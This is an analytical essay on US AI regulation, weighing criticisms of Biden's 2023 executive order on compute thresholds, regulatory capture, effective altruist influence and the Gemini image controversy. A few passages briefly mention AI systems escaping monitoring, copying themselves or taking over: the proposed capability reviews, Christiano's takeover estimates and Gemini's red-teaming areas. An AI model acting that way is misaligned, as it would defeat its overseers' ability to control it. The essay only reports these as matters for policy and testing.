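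Falling computing costs would have taken longer to matter. If the price of an operation halves every two years, a $140 million training run costs $35 million after four years and about $9 million after eight. A fixed threshold would then apply to many ordinary technology companies within a decade, unless officials raised it.

Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the operations needed to build a given model, so a developer can build something more dangerous while staying under a fixed threshold. At the sixfold annual gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take 216 times fewer three years later, or about 4.6 × 10²³. That is less than Meta used to train Llama 2. The figure is too precise to trust, but it illustrates the problem. Officials who leave the threshold alone will miss increasingly capable models. If they lower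 it to keep up, they will eventually reach the small developers Chau worried about.

### How much compute did the models of 2026 use?

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

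In the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that because Kaplan said "most," his statement is consistent with a higher figure for Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos. But backslashN noted that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, so the company was not getting under 10²⁶ by leaving that stage out.

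If Biden's default threshold were still in force, one of the leading AI companies could have released most of its 2026 models without crossing it. The cluster rule might still have applied to the machines. But the model threshold would have been too loose, not too strict as Chau feared, because it would have exempted some of the most capable systems in the world along with the small developers.

Kaplan's data also show why a single number is a poor measure of risk. He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's Pachocki to limit AI development partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.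 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, which makes comparisons between them rough, but each of these comparisons is within one company. The results are evidence against using loss rather than compute, but the same point applies to compute, because what a developer does with its computing power matters as well as how much it uses.

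Compute is still useful to regulators. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats a threshold as a way to pick out the models that deserve reports and evaluations, and Biden used it in much this way. A threshold can be crude as long as it catches most of the dangerous models and few of the others. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations now seems to catch few of the others but miss too many of the dangerous ones.

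The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, and by October 2026 a draft federal bill did so. Anthropic drafted the bill and set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that in November he argued richer companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. He put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

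Chau's supporters would have needed this argument in 2023, and it is stronger now than it was then. On the same assumptions as before, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford but an independent programmer still can't. But Sacks's comparison with 10²⁷ makes the proposed threshold look more excessive than it is, because Kaplan's disclosure means that some frontier models used far less compute than that.

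Legislators can also protect small companies directly. SB 53, the AI safety law that California adopted in 2025, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This revenue threshold addresses the concern about start-ups better than any compute threshold could. But narrow laws leave gaps. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, which Scott Wiener, the law's author, considered a mistake.

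### Review by capability

In 2026 the Trump administration considered a more demanding approach and then backed away from it. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Officials also seemed to be considering a requirement that companies share their models with the government before release. The technology industry and others in the White House objected. Under the order Trump signed in June, sharing is voluntary and has a 30-day limit, and the review depends on a model's capabilities rather than its training compute. CSIS described even this order as an admission that the administration had to do something.

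Small developers have little to fear from a voluntary review, but they would have more to fear from a mandatory one. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's proposal would test a finished model's capabilities and whether it can escape monitoring, and would assess how much AI contributes to building new systems. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. This would measure danger much better than counting operations does, but it would cost far more than the reports Biden wanted.

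Opponents of compute thresholds rarely mention that a developer can multiply three numbers before training begins and know that the rule does not apply. Under a rule based on dangerous capabilities, the developer would have to build and test the model to find out. For a small company with an open-weight model and no safety team, the 10²⁶ threshold was about as easy to follow as any rule a regulator could write.

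## Was the order captured by interest groups, and did it lead to political censorship?

Chau's side used "regulatory capture" for two different accusations. The first, made in the manifesto, is that established companies use agencies and licenses to shut out competitors. The second, made in Chau's Federalist op-ed of April 2024, is that effective altruists and their donors gain influence inside the government. The order's text provides little support for the accusation against the companies. Effective altruists had allies and access in Washington, but Chau did not show that they controlled the order. His claim that the order made Google's AI politically biased depends on a misreading of one sentence.

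### Did the big companies write the rules?

The Alliance for the Future asserts that "legacy players try to regulate their newer competition out of existence" but offers no evidence that they did so here. Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, made a fuller case in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published days after Biden signed the order. He asks readers to imagine that, when databases were new, the government had let only IBM build large ones, under rules IBM had helped write. He thinks Biden did much the same for the leading AI companies.

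Sinofsky admits he has "no idea" where the compute thresholds came from. He guesses that companies testifying before Congress suggested them and picked numbers that would not interfere with their plans. He also counts 29 senior officials with a role in overseeing AI, and argues that only the largest companies could deal with them all. He thinks even the immigration provisions, which he likes, would favor big firms, because they can afford to rewrite job descriptions to fit.

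Chau's guess about the thresholds is plausible, since probably no model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time, and the leading companies could carry on as before. But a threshold too high to affect OpenAI wouldn't affect its smaller rivals either. A rule protects established firms when it burdens newcomers more, whereas these reporting duties fell on the largest developers.

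The point about the 29 officials is better. Most were instructed to write reports or guidance, which a start-up could ignore unless it sold to the government or worked in a regulated industry such as health care. In those markets, paperwork favors companies with large legal departments. That could happen without any company planning it, and Sinofsky allows for this when he calls the order "at the very least enormously beneficial to incumbents".

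The best reason to suspect the large companies is that one of them had asked for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Biden did not create one, but he told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot program giving outside researchers access to computing power and data. His administration also promised in the order to address dominant firms' use of chips, cloud storage and data to disadvantage competitors. Such a promise is easy to make, but a company that had captured the order would hardly have asked for it.

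Suspicion of regulatory capture continued after the order ended. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors.

### Effective altruists in the government

In The Federalist, Chau accused a different group, effective altruists. He began with Paul Christiano, whom the administration had just made head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Christiano's job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. Chau called him a leader of effective altruism but left out his technical record. At OpenAI, Christiano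 had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its further training. He worked under the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the institute relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing.

Some people at NIST may have shared Chau's unease. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said staff members had threatened to resign over the expected appointment. If the sources were right, the appointment was divisive, and the agency's staff as a whole had not embraced effective altruism.

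Chau also wrote that Christiano believed in a "50/50" chance of AI causing the extinction of all humanity. SiliconANGLE (2024) traces the figure to a podcast the year before, in which Christiano was asked about "doom", a vaguer word. He had also published separate estimates in 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces:

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
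| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years | 46% |

The 46% is close to "50/50", but it includes futures in which people survive. It is the sum of the 22% for a takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most people would die in that period, so his figure for extinction could be at most 20%. Chau therefore more than doubled it, though many of his readers would also have been alarmed by a federal official whose figure was 20%.

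Chau's most serious allegation is "direct pay for play". He writes that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, met Biden after spending over $50 million to elect him. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, the charity whose definition of AGI Chau used in his technical essay. *New story about Dustin Moskovitz*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a news report that partly supports Chau. The reporter thought Moskovitz had probably done more than any other donor to make Biden president, but also wrote that the two men had never met before. Chau includes no reply from Moskovitz. He also doesn't identify anything Biden did in return or show that they met before Biden signed the order, so the allegation remains unproved.

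Better evidence of influence came in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows through an organization called Horizon. Current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees important to AI rules. This looks much more like the "pipeline" Chau describes than a single appointment does. The reporting shows that people with this funding were in a position to influence policy, but not what they changed.

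The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* later pursued the same question. In it, Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, responded that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken instructions only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts from outside the government. The newspaper also reported that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Chau did not make this argument, but a donor who funds work on AI regulation and owns part of a leading AI company has a possible conflict of interest, which would combine the two kinds of capture.

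Chau instead cites a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that he calls "Open Philanthropy-linked" without explaining the link. In the passages he quotes, a new federal agency could declare an emergency, seize model weights, keep named people away from AI hardware and halt frontier AI development altogether. These powers would be extraordinary, but Chau concedes that the bill was unlikely to pass, and Biden's order contained none of them. He responds that groups funded by Open Philanthropy hoped to get the same result "by fiat", through officials like Christiano.

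Three months later he was less worried. When the NTIA advised against restricting open-weight models, Chau called it "great news if you worried about a doomsday cult taking over the US government" in *Doomsday Isn’t Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, published in From the New World. He also praised the agency's approach to biological weapons. Officials carrying out the order had rejected the policy he most associated with effective altruism, which is hard to explain if the movement controlled them.

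The op-ed's other claim, that effective altruists held together a coalition of left-wing groups, is the weakest. Some of the best-known critics of algorithmic discrimination, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had publicly attacked the pause letter for dwelling on hypothetical dangers and neglecting present harms. Sinofsky explains the order's breadth more simply, saying that the White House collected requests from many constituencies and tried to include them all.

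### Equity and private thought

In section 2(d) of the order, Biden said he would not tolerate AI that disadvantages people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". His examples were hiring, housing and health care, where an automated decision can deny someone a job or a home. Those decisions are different from a chatbot's political opinions, but his definition of red-teaming included tests for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", a phrase an official could stretch to cover what a chatbot writes. The definition did not require anyone to run such a test.

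Chau made his broadest argument about censorship in From the New World's *Thou Shalt Not Censor Thought*, an attack on a report about AI accountability. He observes that the law on threats, fraud and impersonation has traditionally dealt with communication between people, not with a threat uttered in an empty room. People also use language models alone, to do research and organize their ideas, so he wants the government to regulate only what they share. He says rules for the model itself would put political controls into "the twenty-first century equivalent of your text editor".

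This distinction is useful when someone drafts an essay with a chatbot, but less so when an employer uses an AI system to reject applicants, because that is neither private thought nor a conversation. Under it, the government would also have no way to act early when a model privately teaches someone to make a weapon.

Chau wrongly says that Biden's order directed NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024). The report grew out of a request for public comment from April 2023, six months before the order. As *Talking to a Brick Wall* describes, Biden asked the agency for a separate public consultation on dual-use foundation models. The agency's staff did write that a few of the report's recommendations elaborated on themes in the order.

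Two of the eight recommendations come closest to what Chau feared. The agency wanted the government to support datasets that test AI systems for "equity, efficacy, and other attributes", and it wanted mandatory independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, in some cases before release. A later administration could have combined these and made developers pass an equity test before releasing a model. But the agency was only giving advice, and it proposed no political standard for a model's answers. As evidence of such a standard, Chau cites a passage in which the agency relays commenters' suggestion that ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct also consider their use of AI. His conclusion that all AI companies would have to become as ideological as Google does not follow from that passage.

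### What Google wrote about the order

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app found that it drew black Nazis and female Founding Fathers, and that it often refused to draw white people. Google suspended the app's ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense.

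Chau also blamed the government, and he made the claim more strongly each time. In his original post, *Google Gemini’s Woke Catechism* in From the New World, he wrote that the order "likely contributed" and that it might take a legal or congressional inquiry to find out how much. In the manifesto, he wrote that the order was "motivating" Google's content policies. In his op-ed in The Blaze, after the 2024 election, he wrote that Google had "openly stated it was adhering to the requirements" in the order.

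Google did not say this. The sentence Chau relies on, from its technical report *Gemini* (2023), explains how the company chose outside groups to test the model. Google picked them for expertise in various areas, "including those outlined within" the order, the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House, and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. The areas included weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, and models that copy themselves.

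These groups did not train Gemini. Google gave them several weeks to test a December 2023 version that had already gone through safety training. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, but could not see the model's weights. In July 2024 Chau nevertheless described them as the team "tasked with Gemini's indoctrination".

His suspicion has some basis. The areas for testing also included "representational and distributional harms," and Google's staff could have used the results to adjust later versions. But the same list included "neutrality and factuality," and an outside tester who took that item seriously would have complained about the images of black Nazis.

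In The Blaze, Chau also dates Google's paper to early 2023, before the order was issued. This is probably a slip, since he had dated it to 2024 in The Federalist. Google first published the paper in December 2023 and later expanded it.

Chau blames three datasets in particular, but they are an unlikely cause of the images. WinoBias tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to when the answer goes against a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering includes questions with too little information to answer, and a model that guesses from a stereotype gets them wrong. RealToxicityPrompts supplies the beginnings of sentences and measures how offensive the model's continuations are. All three date from 2018 to 2021 and test how models handle text, while the picture feature used a separate image model, Imagen 2.

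Chau has better evidence for his claim that chatbots lean left. In The Blaze, he cites research from July 2024 that found a leaning toward the Democratic presidential nominee. But such a leaning could have many causes, and his own work suggests that the order wasn't one of them. In 2023 he reported on what he considered deliberate left-wing bias in ChatGPT, and he wrote that OpenAI made GPT-4, which came out seven months before the order, more moderate after a public backlash. The manifesto also quotes a Google insider who told the news site Pirate Wires that staff spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity, which suggests that Google did not need pressure from the White House. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, warns that we may never know how much of Google's behavior was deliberate.

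### From Biden's order to Trump's

In The Blaze, Chau proposed an "AI czar" to undo what agencies had done under the order, and Trump gave David Sacks such a role in December 2024. Chau also wanted Trump to ban the equity, climate, "algorithmic justice" and AI safety goals tied to the order, along with related audits. He wanted a ban on datasets and metrics that enforce equity standards too, including the three from Google's paper. He did not make clear whether the ban on datasets and metrics would apply only to federal agencies or also to private developers. If it applied to developers, the government would be telling companies how to test the politics of their models, which he had accused Biden of doing.

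Chau's best proposal was for agencies to publish all the feedback they give AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models, and he complained that nobody outside knew what changes it had recommended. Publishing the feedback might expose security weaknesses, so officials would have to withhold some details. But publication would let people check for political pressure from either party, and it would have helped settle his allegation about Google.

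In December 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee made a similar case in an interim report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. They argued that the Biden administration had tried to control AI to suppress speech, and that the government should stay out of companies' decisions about bias and misinformation. The following March, the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about AI. Chau had called for this kind of inquiry in his first post on Gemini. Jordan's inquiry is not known to have produced a document that ties federal officials to Google's images.

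Trump went further than asking the government to stay out when he signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. The order, which mentions a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, requires companies that sell language models to federal agencies to keep them free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) calls this "coerced ideological compliance" and says nobody has defined ideological bias. As an example of how officials might use such a vague standard, it cites Missouri's attorney general, who had written to four technology companies because their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

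Brookings adds that the largest companies can absorb the cost and legal risk of complying, but small developers may not. This is the same complaint the manifesto makes about regulation, but Brookings applies it to a policy that Chau's side had wanted.

Supporters of Trump's 2025 order can reply that a government may decide what it buys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, accepts that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views. It objects to using federal contracts to change what everyone else can get, since companies often put features they built for a large customer into their public products. Chau suggested a similar mechanism for Biden's order, in which informal pressure changes a commercial model. That mechanism is more plausible for Trump's order, because Trump attached a condition about political content to federal money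 and Biden did not.

In July 2024, Chau warned that if a Republican administration made AI reflect a nationalist worldview, the result might be an "ideologically reversed Gemini", and said that good AI needs an environment free of political pressure. He is not known to have commented on the 2025 order.

A company can avoid the 2025 order by not selling to the government, but it could not so easily avoid the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In July 2026 the commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the premise speculative.
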